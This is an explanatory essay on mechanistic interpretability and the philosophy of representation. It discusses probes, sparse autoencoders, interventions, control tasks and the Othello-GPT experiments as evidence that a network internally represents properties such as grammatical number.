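# When a decoded feature counts as a genuine internal representation in neural networks

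## Activity patterns, features and the question of what they represent

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic. No programmer decides what any one part is for, and the people who build a network usually cannot say how it arrives at its answers. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by examining the network's internal computations. They often report that a network "represents" something, such as that a noun is plural, that a square on a game board is occupied, or that a review is hostile.

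Psychologists and neuroscientists also make claims about representation in minds and brains, but Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, find "a marked lack of agreement" across these fields about what the word means. Some of the disagreement is verbal and goes away once the terms are clear. The rest is about whether a claim like "this layer represents plural" states a fact about the network or is only a convenient way to describe it.

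### Units, directions and the tools for reading them

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes one number from its inputs, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones. Researchers call the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input its activation vector. For a layer of 500 units, it is often useful to treat this vector as a point in a 500-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. A direction in this space specifies the proportions in which the units' values change together. For example, unit 3 might rise by two whenever unit 40 falls by one. Some directions run along a single unit's axis, but most involve many units.

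A probe, or decoder, is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property from activation vectors. The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines it as a function from activation vectors to probabilities. For example, it might return 0.9 for "plural subject" and 0.1 for "singular subject" for a given sentence. The researcher fits the probe on labelled examples and tests it on new ones. The probe counts as successful if its average error on the new examples stays below a chosen threshold. It is not part of the network and does not affect how the network runs.

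An intervention is a change that researchers make to the network's activity partway through a run. They may set a unit to zero, replace the activation vector with one from another input, or move the vector some distance along a direction. They then let the remaining layers finish and compare the output with what it would have been without the change.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that each direction has a coefficient for how strongly it is present, and that the sum only approximates the original vector. Researchers name the property before they train a probe, but they label an autoencoder's directions after training, by looking at which inputs activate each one.

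Researchers often combine these tools. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used an autoencoder to intervene on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B. The researchers worked with pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents near the cars", which calls for "were", and "The parent near the cars", which calls for "was". For each grammatical concept, they picked one dictionary direction by inspecting the inputs that activated it. They then changed its coefficient and let the rest of the network run on the altered activity.

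### A layer of two units

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a layer with only two units. Suppose the inputs are the four third-person forms of "to be". A plural form adds (1, 1) to the activation vector, that is, 1 to each unit, and a past-tense form adds (1, -1). "Is" has neither property, so its vector is (0, 0), while "were" has both, so its vector is the sum, (2, 0).

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Half the sum ("plural") | Half the difference ("past") |
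|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| are | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| was | 1 | -1 | 0 | 1 |
| were | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If unit 1 is 1, the word could be "are" or "was", which differ in both number and tense. If unit 2 is 0, it could be "is" or "were", which also differ in both, so neither value alone gives the number or the tense. The two units together identify the word. Half their sum is 1 for the plural forms and 0 for the singular ones, and half their difference (unit 1 minus unit 2) is 1 for the past forms and 0 for the present ones. A probe for "plural" therefore needs only a weight of one half on each unit.

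The two directions are at right angles, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (-1) = 0, so a change along one does not affect the reading of the other. Two units allow only two directions at right angles, so the direction for a third property would have to overlap with the others, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

How well an intervention on this layer works depends on whether it follows the directions. Adding (1, 1) to the vector for "was" gives (2, 0), which is exactly what later layers would have received for "were". Raising only unit 1 by 1 in the vector for "is" gives (1, 0), which matches none of the four words and puts both readings at one half. An experimenter who changed one unit at a time would get mixed effects on number and tense, and might well conclude that the layer has no clear connection with either.

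An autoencoder could also go wrong here. Ideally, its dictionary would contain only (1, 1) and (1, -1). But adding a third entry, (2, 0), allows "were" to be written with one direction instead of two, and training that rewards short sums will favour the larger dictionary. The researcher would then find a direction for the word "were" alongside those for "plural" and "past", although nothing in the construction of the layer sets that word apart. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Position* that a trained autoencoder provides a sparse way of rewriting the data, but this does not show that its directions are the only ones that would work.

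The example is artificial, but real networks have something like it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how Pythia-70m, a small language model, gets from a noun to a verb that agrees with it. Most of the components found for the subject's number were high for plural and low for singular, so singular was mostly the resting state, as it is in the table. One plural-noun component had a strong effect in all four datasets. On the most important route from noun to verb, plural nouns suppressed a component that selects singular verbs by default.

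### Vehicle and content

The claim "the layer represents plural" relates something inside the network to something outside it. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. On a paper map, the ink is the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a vehicle as an internal signal or aspect of activity whose function is to encode a content. Vehicles act on one another and eventually produce the output. The content is the object, property or fact that the vehicle stands for, and it makes sense of why the vehicles interact as they do.

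In the two-unit layer, activity along the direction (1, 1) is the obvious candidate for the vehicle. Harding prefers to treat the whole pattern as the vehicle, meaning the set of activation vectors the layer produces across all the inputs of a task, because a single vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it. In the table, for example, the vector for "are" is a pair of ones, which can't be interpreted without knowing the vectors for the other words.

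What the network represents and which part of it does the representing are separate questions, and a complete answer to one may leave the other open. Every number in the table is known, but the numbers do not determine what is represented. Half the sum is 1 for "are" and "were", which are the plural forms but also the two words that end in "-re". Further arithmetic on the same four words cannot settle whether the content is "plural" or "ends in -re".

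### What researchers mean by "feature"

In the interpretability literature, "feature" can mean either a vehicle (the part of a network that represents something) or a content (what is represented). The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples from two founding papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) describe features as things that weights connect, which makes them parts of the network, but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are what the neurons represent. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for properties of the input, but occasionally for the detectors of those properties.

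Even among people who mean something internal, usage varies. Joshi and colleagues list four things that go by the name:

- a single unit, such as unit 1 in the table
- a direction, such as (1, 1)
- an element of an autoencoder's dictionary, which may or may not be a direction one would have picked by hand
- a node in a circuit, where a circuit is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour

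The choice between units and directions depends partly on architecture. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that some layers apply a non-linear function to each unit separately, which gives the units' axes a special status. In the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a modern language model adds its results, no operation singles out the units' axes, so a meaningful direction can point anywhere.

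Definitions of a feature also differ in whether they include a causal claim, and this difference matters more for what counts as representation. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is a subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional slice of the space in which the researcher describes the layer's activity, and showing that it means anything takes further evidence. For Barez and colleagues, it is a geometric structure whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. If the layers after the two-unit layer ignored half the sum of the two units' activities, the line through (1, 1) would still be a feature in the geometric sense, and a probe would still read number from it without error, but the layer would have no feature for "plural" in the causal sense. A report that a layer "has a plural feature" may therefore be nearly trivial in one paper and a substantial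 finding in another, and training a probe is not enough to justify the causal claim.

### What the claim amounts to

People in machine learning, as Harding notes, often use "representation" loosely to mean any intermediate activation vector. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, cites a complaint by the philosopher William Ramsey that practitioners apply the word to virtually any causal step between input and output. In that sense, every layer represents by definition, so whether it does is not an empirical question.

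The sense of "representation" at issue here is stricter, because it has to support explanations. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the mistake by saying the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. For that explanation to be true, some component of the model must represent a word's part of speech, must have represented "waltzes" incorrectly, and must have affected the verdict. The explanation does not require BERT as a whole to believe or understand anything about grammar.

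From accounts of representation in cognitive science Harding draws three conditions:

- **Information:** the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent the property for some input.

It makes sense to take information, use and error in this order, since a network cannot use information that its activity does not carry, and it is hard to say what would count as an error in a state that affects nothing. Harding offers them as building blocks rather than a strict definition. Yetman has a similar list, though without a separate entry for error: the state must carry information about a property that the system can exploit, exploiting that information must enable robust behaviour concerning the property, and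 the state must play a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient for representation and leaves open whether all are necessary.

Realists hold that the two-unit layer literally represents plural if it meets the right conditions, however anyone describes it. Deflationists accept that the vehicle exists and has causal effects, but treat its content as a gloss that researchers add for their own purposes. Eliminativists deny that the layer represents plural, because nothing in it functions as a representation.

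Yetman is a realist about at least some of what large language models do. The best-known deflationist is Frances Egan. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she denies that any special relation holds between a mental state and what it is about, and she adds that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe the resulting view as realism about vehicles combined with pragmatism about content. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents it as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, which treats talk of representation as a useful fiction. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, doubts that deflationism is a stable position. He examines three versions and argues that each either misdescribes what scientists do or amounts to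 realism or eliminativism.

Harding calls the view that neural networks have no internal representations an error theory. If it were right, one could explain a network by how it moves points around in a high-dimensional space, or by the input-output function it computes, but no account between these two, in terms such as "plural" and "past", would be true. She finds it compelling that current models do have internal representations of linguistic properties, though her framework does not assume it. Sprevak and Fallon report a related argument from neuroscience, by John Krakauer and Ramsey, that "causal mediators" with no content often explain and predict as well as representations do.

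All three camps can accept every number in the table and the result of every intervention. Data would settle some disputes about content. For example, feeding the network "dogs" and "fire" would soon show whether half the sum follows plurality or the letters "-re". Separating "plural" from "calls for a plural verb" is much harder, because the two almost always go together in the subjects of English sentences. A realist expects some fact about the network, its training or its task to favour one of these contents, or to show that the vehicle's content is no more specific than what they share. A deflationist would choose according to the researcher's purposes. An eliminativist sees no contents to choose between, only a quantity that rises for some words and changes which verb comes next.

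## What it shows that information can be decoded

Information is the easiest of Harding's three conditions on representation to test. If a probe can tell singular from plural subjects in sentences it wasn't trained on, the layer it reads carries information about number. Many researchers go further and conclude that the layer represents number. Neuroscientists often draw the same kind of conclusion from brain recordings. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that this inference relies on a false principle, which they call the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence about what those patterns represent.

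### The argument for the decoder's dictum

In a typical experiment, people lie in a scanner and look at stripes that slant one way or the other. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers then use a probe called a linear classifier, which predicts the slant from a weighted sum of the voxel values. They fit it on part of the data and test it on the rest. If it predicts the slant more accurately than chance, the pattern of voxel values contains information about the slant.

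Neuroscientists seldom explain why decoding should also reveal what the brain represents, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument for them:

1. Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about what the person saw.
2. If a group of neurons represents something through its joint activity, there must be some way to decode it, since the brain has to read its own signals.
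3. A representation is a state that carries information and has a suitable format for functioning as a carrier of it.
4. Linear classifiers work in much the same way as the brain's own procedures for reading its signals.
5. So if a linear classifier can decode a property from the activity, this is good evidence that the activity represents the property.

The argument from linear decoding depends mostly on a comparison between the classifier and the brain. A linear classifier only adds up weighted signals, which is roughly what one neuron can do with its inputs, so its success seems to show that the brain could use the information too. Researchers would reject the same argument for non-linear classifiers, because these can extract information that the brain could not use.

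### Why information alone is not enough

Without that comparison, decoding would show only that the information is there, and this turns out to be true of far too many things. The standard measure of information makes the problem precise. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a probe is best understood as a way of estimating mutual information:

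I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property and R is the activation vector. The entropy H(T) measures, in bits, how uncertain the property's value is before the activation vector is known. It equals −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), summed over the possible values t. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once the activation vector is known.

In the two-unit layer described earlier, suppose that "is", "are", "was" and "were" are equally common. Grammatical number is then singular or plural with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. Half the sum of the two units determines number, so the mutual information between the layer and number is 1 bit. Unit 1 alone determines number for "is" and "were" but not for "are" and "was". On average, half a bit of uncertainty remains, so unit 1 carries half a bit of information about number.

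Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly for a real network, but a probe's average cross-entropy can never fall below it. Subtracting that cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A weak probe gives a loose bound, so a failure to decode never proves that information is absent. Researchers who want to know how much information there is should use the most powerful probe they can train.

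A layer's activity R is computed from the input sentence S, so it cannot contain more information than the sentence does about a property T, such as number. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R). Pimentel and colleagues also show that the two sides are equal for BERT if no two sentences produce the same activation vectors, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers. Under that assumption, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so BERT's activity contains exactly as much information about syntax as the words themselves.

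If a network can recognise a dog in a photograph, the pixels already contain the information that a dog is there, and the activity of a person's retina contains it too when they look at the photograph. If carrying this information were enough to represent dogs, the pixels and the retina would represent them at least as well as any later stage does, and there would be no reason to single out a hidden layer.

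Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much information BERT's vectors add to a simple baseline, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. The part of speech of an English word had an entropy of 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and fastText's left 0.39, a difference of 0.16 bits. BERT's vectors added information in five of the eleven languages tested. In Basque they measured 0.06 bits less informative than fastText's, which is impossible in principle because BERT's vector for a word determines which word it is. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. They conclude that researchers should ask how easy the information is to extract, since the amount is not in doubt.

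### Information in a readable format

The usual fix is to require that the information be in a format that a simple reader can use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to apply it. Similarly, the retina's output contains the identity of every object in view, but that identity becomes easy to read only after several more stages of processing.

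Researchers commonly treat linear readability as a proxy for whether the network can use a property, because a unit in the next layer usually starts by computing a weighted sum of the previous layer's activity. If a linear probe can read a property, a single later unit could respond to it.

A layer can carry full information about a property and still fail this test. In the two-unit layer, the activity identifies the word, so it also determines whether the word is plural or past but not both, which is true only of "are" and "was". But no linear probe can read this property. "Are" and "was" lie at (1, 1) and (1, -1), and "is" and "were" lie at (0, 0) and (2, 0), so both pairs have their midpoint at (1, 0). A straight line with one pair on each side would have to put that point on both sides at once. A slightly more complex reader, which checks whether unit 1 equals 1, reads the property correctly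 for all four words.

Hidden layers cannot add information, but they can make information that only a complex reader could extract available to a weighted sum. Whether a format is usable depends on what the reader can compute, however, and Baker and colleagues point out that the linear standard can be too strict or too lenient. It may exclude information that the brain can use, because real neurons can perform some non-linear operations. It may also accept weighted sums that no neuron could compute, because each neuron receives signals from only a small fraction of the others.

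### Why linear decoding can mislead

Ritchie and colleagues accept that linear classifiers are biologically plausible, but they object that these classifiers are still "informationally greedy". A classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

Their main example is the primary visual cortex, or V1, where neuroscientists know a good deal about how cells encode the slant of a line. Cells that prefer similar slants sit together in columns, and a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve them, yet linear classifiers can decode slant from voxels. The classifiers may be using slight, chance differences in how much of each column a voxel samples, large-scale biases in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity at the edges of the stimulus. So even in a region that does represent slant, researchers don't know whether the classifier relies on the same information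 as the brain.

Ritchie and colleagues cite examples from influential studies and reviews to answer the objection that no careful scientist believes the dictum. One of these works, by Kriegeskorte and Bandettini, defines decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity".

Classifiers decode visual motion better from V1 than from MT, even though MT specialises in motion. In one study they reached 86 per cent accuracy in V1 and 65 per cent in MT. This makes it hard to defend the dictum by restricting it to the regions where decoding works best. Poor decoding is also an unreliable sign that a representation is absent. In the face-selective areas of macaque monkeys, recordings from single neurons show a strong representation of face identity, but classifiers could not decode identity from scans of the most forward of these areas.

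A more promising reply requires that the decoded information predict behaviour. In one experiment on recognising shapes, researchers could decode the shape's category from the lateral occipital cortex when people answered correctly but not when they answered wrongly. Decoding from the early visual areas did not differ between correct and wrong answers. These results suggest that only the lateral occipital cortex was driving the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider such links valuable but doubt that they are enough, because a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without being the source the brain draws on. They propose testing whether the geometry of the activity fits a psychological model of the task. For example, if people decide by comparing evidence with a boundary, they should respond faster when their activity patterns are further from the classifier's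 boundary, and two studies found this.

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network exactly, which removes the part of the problem caused by scanners blurring the signal. The central objection still applies, because the weights a probe learns need not resemble those of any later unit in the network. Only changing the activity and observing the output can show directly whether the network depends on the information the probe decodes.

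### What a test on new examples has to rule out

Linear probes are also less restricted than they sound. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover published a count of the ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any d + 1 points, however they are split into two classes, if the points are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie in a common hyperplane. In two dimensions, this means that no three points lie on a line.

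A linear probe in d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers, which are its d weights and a constant. Requiring it to return exactly +1 or -1 for each of d + 1 points gives d + 1 equations, which always have a solution if the points are in general position. With more points, some labellings become impossible. The four words in the two-unit layer can be labelled in sixteen ways, and a line can produce all of them except the one that groups "are" with "was" and its reverse. For 2(d + 1) points in general position, a flat boundary can produce exactly half of the possible labellings.

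In a layer with 4,096 units, a linear probe can usually fit 4,097 examples perfectly, even if the labels come from coin tosses. Researchers then can't learn anything about the layer from the probe's accuracy on its training examples. They need to test it on new examples, where a probe that had only fitted coin tosses would score at chance.

Even when the test sentences are new, they repeat many words from the training sentences, so a probe could learn that "dog" is a noun and "walk" usually a verb without reading part of speech from the activity. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, which the word kept in every sentence. A probe can do well on this control task only by identifying each word and remembering its label. They defined selectivity as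 accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

They tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that combine words with their context. For comparison, they also used a network with ELMo's word vectors but random weights in its context layers. The table gives percentages for a linear probe and for a non-linear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Activity | Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
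|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained context layers | non-linear | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | non-linear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | non-linear | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On the first layer of ELMo, the two probes are almost equally accurate at identifying parts of speech, but the non-linear one is nearly as accurate on random labels. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point. A linear probe on the untrained network scores 96.3, within a point of its scores on both trained layers, so high accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo learned about parts of speech from context. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on the untrained network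 rely more on word identity, which would explain why they are more accurate on random labels.

Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by selectivity. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. They also argue that a probe learning the task is no different, in terms of information, from a layer encoding the answer. That is right for measuring how much information a layer holds, but control tasks are more useful for finding out how a probe reaches its answers, and therefore what format the information is in.

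Even then, selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same linear probe scored 71.2 on random labels in ELMo's first layer and 65.2 in its second, presumably because word identity is harder to read from the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task, after a method that seemed highly selective by other tests scored 74.48 per cent on such a task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposed measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activation vectors. A probe that has to memorise many separate cases makes the message longer, so the measure reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

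### Controls in recent work

Control tasks remain common. Barez and colleagues present them as a standard baseline, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original design, with one random tag per word, to part-of-speech tagging in African languages. Other researchers have adapted control tasks to test for shortcuts that seem likely in their own data.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead the model to a correct direct answer. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied scored higher than this control,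 by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Many recent controls are weaker than this. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of individual examples in a three-class task, and average accuracy fell to 0.332, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. But after this shuffling, nothing a probe learns in training can help it with new examples, so even a probe with unlimited memory would score at chance. The result confirms the chance level, but it can't detect the kind of memorising that Hewitt and Liang found, which carried over to new sentences because each word kept its label.

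Withholding a whole kind of case from a probe's training data can be more informative. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used shuffled labels and also kept entire types of social scenario out of training, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a familiar setting.

A low selectivity score can also mislead. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies had negative selectivity throughout the training of two models. Word identity was so easy to decode that probes predicted random labels attached to words better than the real labels. Selectivity on both tasks still rose steadily during training, so the grammatical information was becoming easier to decode.

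Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem to a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternative explanations of what the network computes. A random network can serve as one such alternative. If a probe gives the same result on it, that result is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

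### Information, usability and use

Even a well-controlled probe result can support claims of different strengths, and people who disagree about it may be using different concepts of representation. Baker and colleagues sort these concepts into three levels.

At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. By this definition, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and every layer of a network represents its input. The definition is useful for studying the mathematical properties of layers, but it counts too many things as represented. A V1 cell that responds to an edge would simultaneously represent the edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of texture.

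At Level 2, the information must also be potentially useful to the system. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether the information is relevant to the system's goals from whether it is in a format the system can use. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the identity of objects may be relevant but hard to read from its retinal signals, while the texture of the walls may be easy to read elsewhere in its brain but irrelevant. Linear probes belong at this level. They can show how a system could perform a task, but the result depends on the researcher's assumptions about what the task is and what the system can read.

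Level 3 requires that the system use the state, so that the state affects later processing or behaviour. The causal definition of a feature also requires this.

Baker and colleagues insist that the levels suit different projects and that higher levels are not better. Level 3 would exclude a foreign phrase that someone has memorised without understanding it, although the phrase may later help them learn the language. Usability is not enough for the explanations Harding has in mind, such as why BERT made its mistake over "waltzes", because a state at Level 2 can be relevant and easy to read but have no effect.

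### A definition based on readout alone

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, argue for defining what neural activity represents only by what can be decoded from it. They begin with a problem for the view that activity represents whatever caused it. If someone mistakes a rope for a snake, the rope caused the activity in their visual cortex, so on this view the activity represents a rope and there is no error to explain.

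They define an activation vector h as representing a signal s if and only if π(h) = s, where π is some procedure for reading signals from activity. What caused h does not matter. Vectors that give the same reading represent the same thing, so one content corresponds to a whole region of activation space. To define error, they add a reference mapping that gives the true signal for each input. A vector misrepresents when the reading differs from the true signal, provided that the system and the reader get at least two different signals right on other occasions. This condition excludes a reader that always returns the same answer. In the rope case, π is the person's report, the true signal is "rope" and the reading is "snake".

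The two-unit layer can go wrong in the same way. Suppose noise moves the vector for "was" from (1, -1) to (1.8, 0.3). Half the sum of the two values is now 1.05, so a reader that treats anything above one half as plural returns "plural" for a singular word. This gives a purely informational theory an account of error, which Level 1 lacks.

Onoo and colleagues also measured how large these regions are in real networks. They added noise to activation vectors, then searched for an input whose activation vector best matched the noisy one. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network, they recovered images almost exactly even when the noise had reduced the correlation with the original vector to 0.3. They could also recover most of the words from heavily altered vectors in the lower layers of BERT, but not in GPT-2. These results are evidence against the view that only one exact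 vector can carry a given content, and they show that detail can survive in layers that seem to abstract away from it.

How much the definition explains depends on the choice of reader. In the rope example, the reader is the person's own report, so the account already draws on how the system uses its activity. In the experiments, the reader is a search by the researchers, who have access to the whole network. If that search inverted the network perfectly, it would recover the true input from every undisturbed vector, so no such vector could misrepresent its input. A trained probe, by contrast, can make errors of its own. When it returns "plural" for "was", the layer may be in the wrong state, or the probe may have misread a state that later layers read correctly. The definition counts both cases as misrepresentation by the layer, unless the chosen reader is part of the network.

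## What it shows that the network uses the information

If the choice between "was" and "were" depends on information about grammatical number in some layer, damaging that information should make the choice less accurate. Harding turns this idea into a precise test.

### Harding's use condition

Whether the condition is met depends on the task, which Harding treats as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A network can therefore use a state for one task but not for another.

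To test the condition on a particular input, the researcher replaces the activation vector h with an altered vector a(h). Harding calls the change an "ablate" intervention if it meets two requirements:

- **The property becomes harder to read.** For every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers, H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)). Here H is the entropy of the probe's prediction, so the probe must become less certain.
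- **Other properties stay as they were.** Successful, plausible probes for every other property give approximately the same predictions before and after the change.

The network uses the information on that input if and only if such an intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way".

Harding asks researchers to check the intervention against every plausible probe because nobody knows which one matches the later layers. Researchers can write down all the arithmetic those layers perform, but no step outputs "plural" or "singular". She suggests considering only linear probes that are no larger than necessary, but allows that either restriction could be wrong for a given network. In practice, the most researchers can do is train several probes and check the intervention against each.

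The phrase "in an expected way" excludes damage unrelated to the feature. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If an intervention on grammatical number moves both to 50 per cent, that is evidence that the model was using number. If the model instead gives 99 per cent to "was", the change concerns tense, and the intervention has probably disturbed some other property. Damage on inputs where number could not matter suggests the same problem.

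A related test, the "modify" intervention, moves the probes' predictions towards a chosen label and again leaves other properties alone. This test is more specific because, if the network uses the information, the output should change to suit the new label. Random damage can easily make an output worse, but it rarely produces the correct output for a different input.

### Removing, adding and swapping on two units

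Researchers make such changes in several ways. In the formulas below, x is the activation vector, d is a direction, and x·d is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The vector y comes from another input. The examples use the two-unit layer, where d = (1, 1) is the direction for "plural".

| Intervention | New vector | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a direction | x - [(x·d)/(d·d)] d | "were", (2, 0) | (1, -1), as for "was" |
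| Add a direction | x + αd, with α = 1 | "was", (1, -1) | (2, 0), as for "were" |
| Swap the whole vector | y | "was" receives "are" | (1, 1), as for "are" |
| Swap along one direction | x + [((y - x)·d)/(d·d)] d | "was" receives the number of "are" | (2, 0), as for "were" |

After the removal, "was" and "were" have the same vector, so no probe can tell them apart, but the removal does not meet Harding's first requirement. Singular words have a reading of zero in this layer, so a probe trained on the original activity would classify every word as singular with high confidence. Later layers that read number in the same way would produce singular verbs. A better intervention sets half the sum of the units to one half, its average over the four words. "Was" and "were" then both become (1.5, -0.5). Number is now uncertain, but tense is intact because half the difference is still 1.

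This works because the directions for number and tense are at right angles. Suppose a past-tense form added (1, 0) instead of (1, -1). "Are" would still be (1, 1), but "was" would be (1, 0). Unit 2 alone would give the number, and unit 1 minus unit 2 would give the tense. Removing the number probe's direction would mean setting unit 2 to zero, which turns "are" into (1, 0), the vector for "was", so an intervention on number would also change the tense. The same problem can arise wherever features are in superposition.

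Adding a direction requires choosing its strength, α. With α = 3, "was" becomes (4, 2), a vector that none of the four words produces, and the later layers may respond to it in ways that reveal little about how they normally work.

Swapping in a whole vector from another input avoids this problem, since the network produces that vector naturally. But the swap changes a single property only if the two inputs differ in that property alone, and such pairs are hard to find outside simple grammatical examples. Harding adds that a swap assumes the other input's vector represents the property correctly. This makes swaps hard to use for diagnosing mistakes such as BERT's over "waltzes".

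### The Othello experiments

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the colours of the discs on the board.

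Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small language model with eight layers and 512-unit activation vectors, to add legal moves to written records of Othello games. Each record was only a list of squares such as "A4", so the training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction on new games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy had an error rate of 0.02 per cent on sequences absent from its training data.

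They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates of at least 20.4 per cent. The best non-linear probe had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, while non-linear probes on a network with random weights had error rates of at least 25.4 per cent. Training had therefore put information about the board into the network's activity, or at least made it much easier to extract.

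To test whether the model used this information, the researchers chose one square and adjusted the activation vector x in small steps until the probe decoded a different state for that square. Each step followed x' = x - α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board. Later layers can recover the original position from earlier activity, so they repeated the edit in five successive layers.

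If the edited board has N legal moves, the model's N most probable moves should be exactly those. The researchers counted the moves it wrongly included and the moves it wrongly left out. Over 1,000 test positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they scored the unedited predictions against the edited board. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The impossible boards are stronger evidence because the model cannot have learned which moves usually follow positions that never occur.

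*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the edits as confirming that the board state has a causal role. The edits come close to Harding's modify intervention, but they rely on one probe and include no separate check that other properties stayed the same. The low error counts are an indirect check, since an edit that also disturbed several other squares would usually have changed which moves were legal. An eliminativist could accept all of this and still call the board state a causal intermediary with no content.

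### A linear code relative to the player

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT linearly encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, which the model does not encode linearly.

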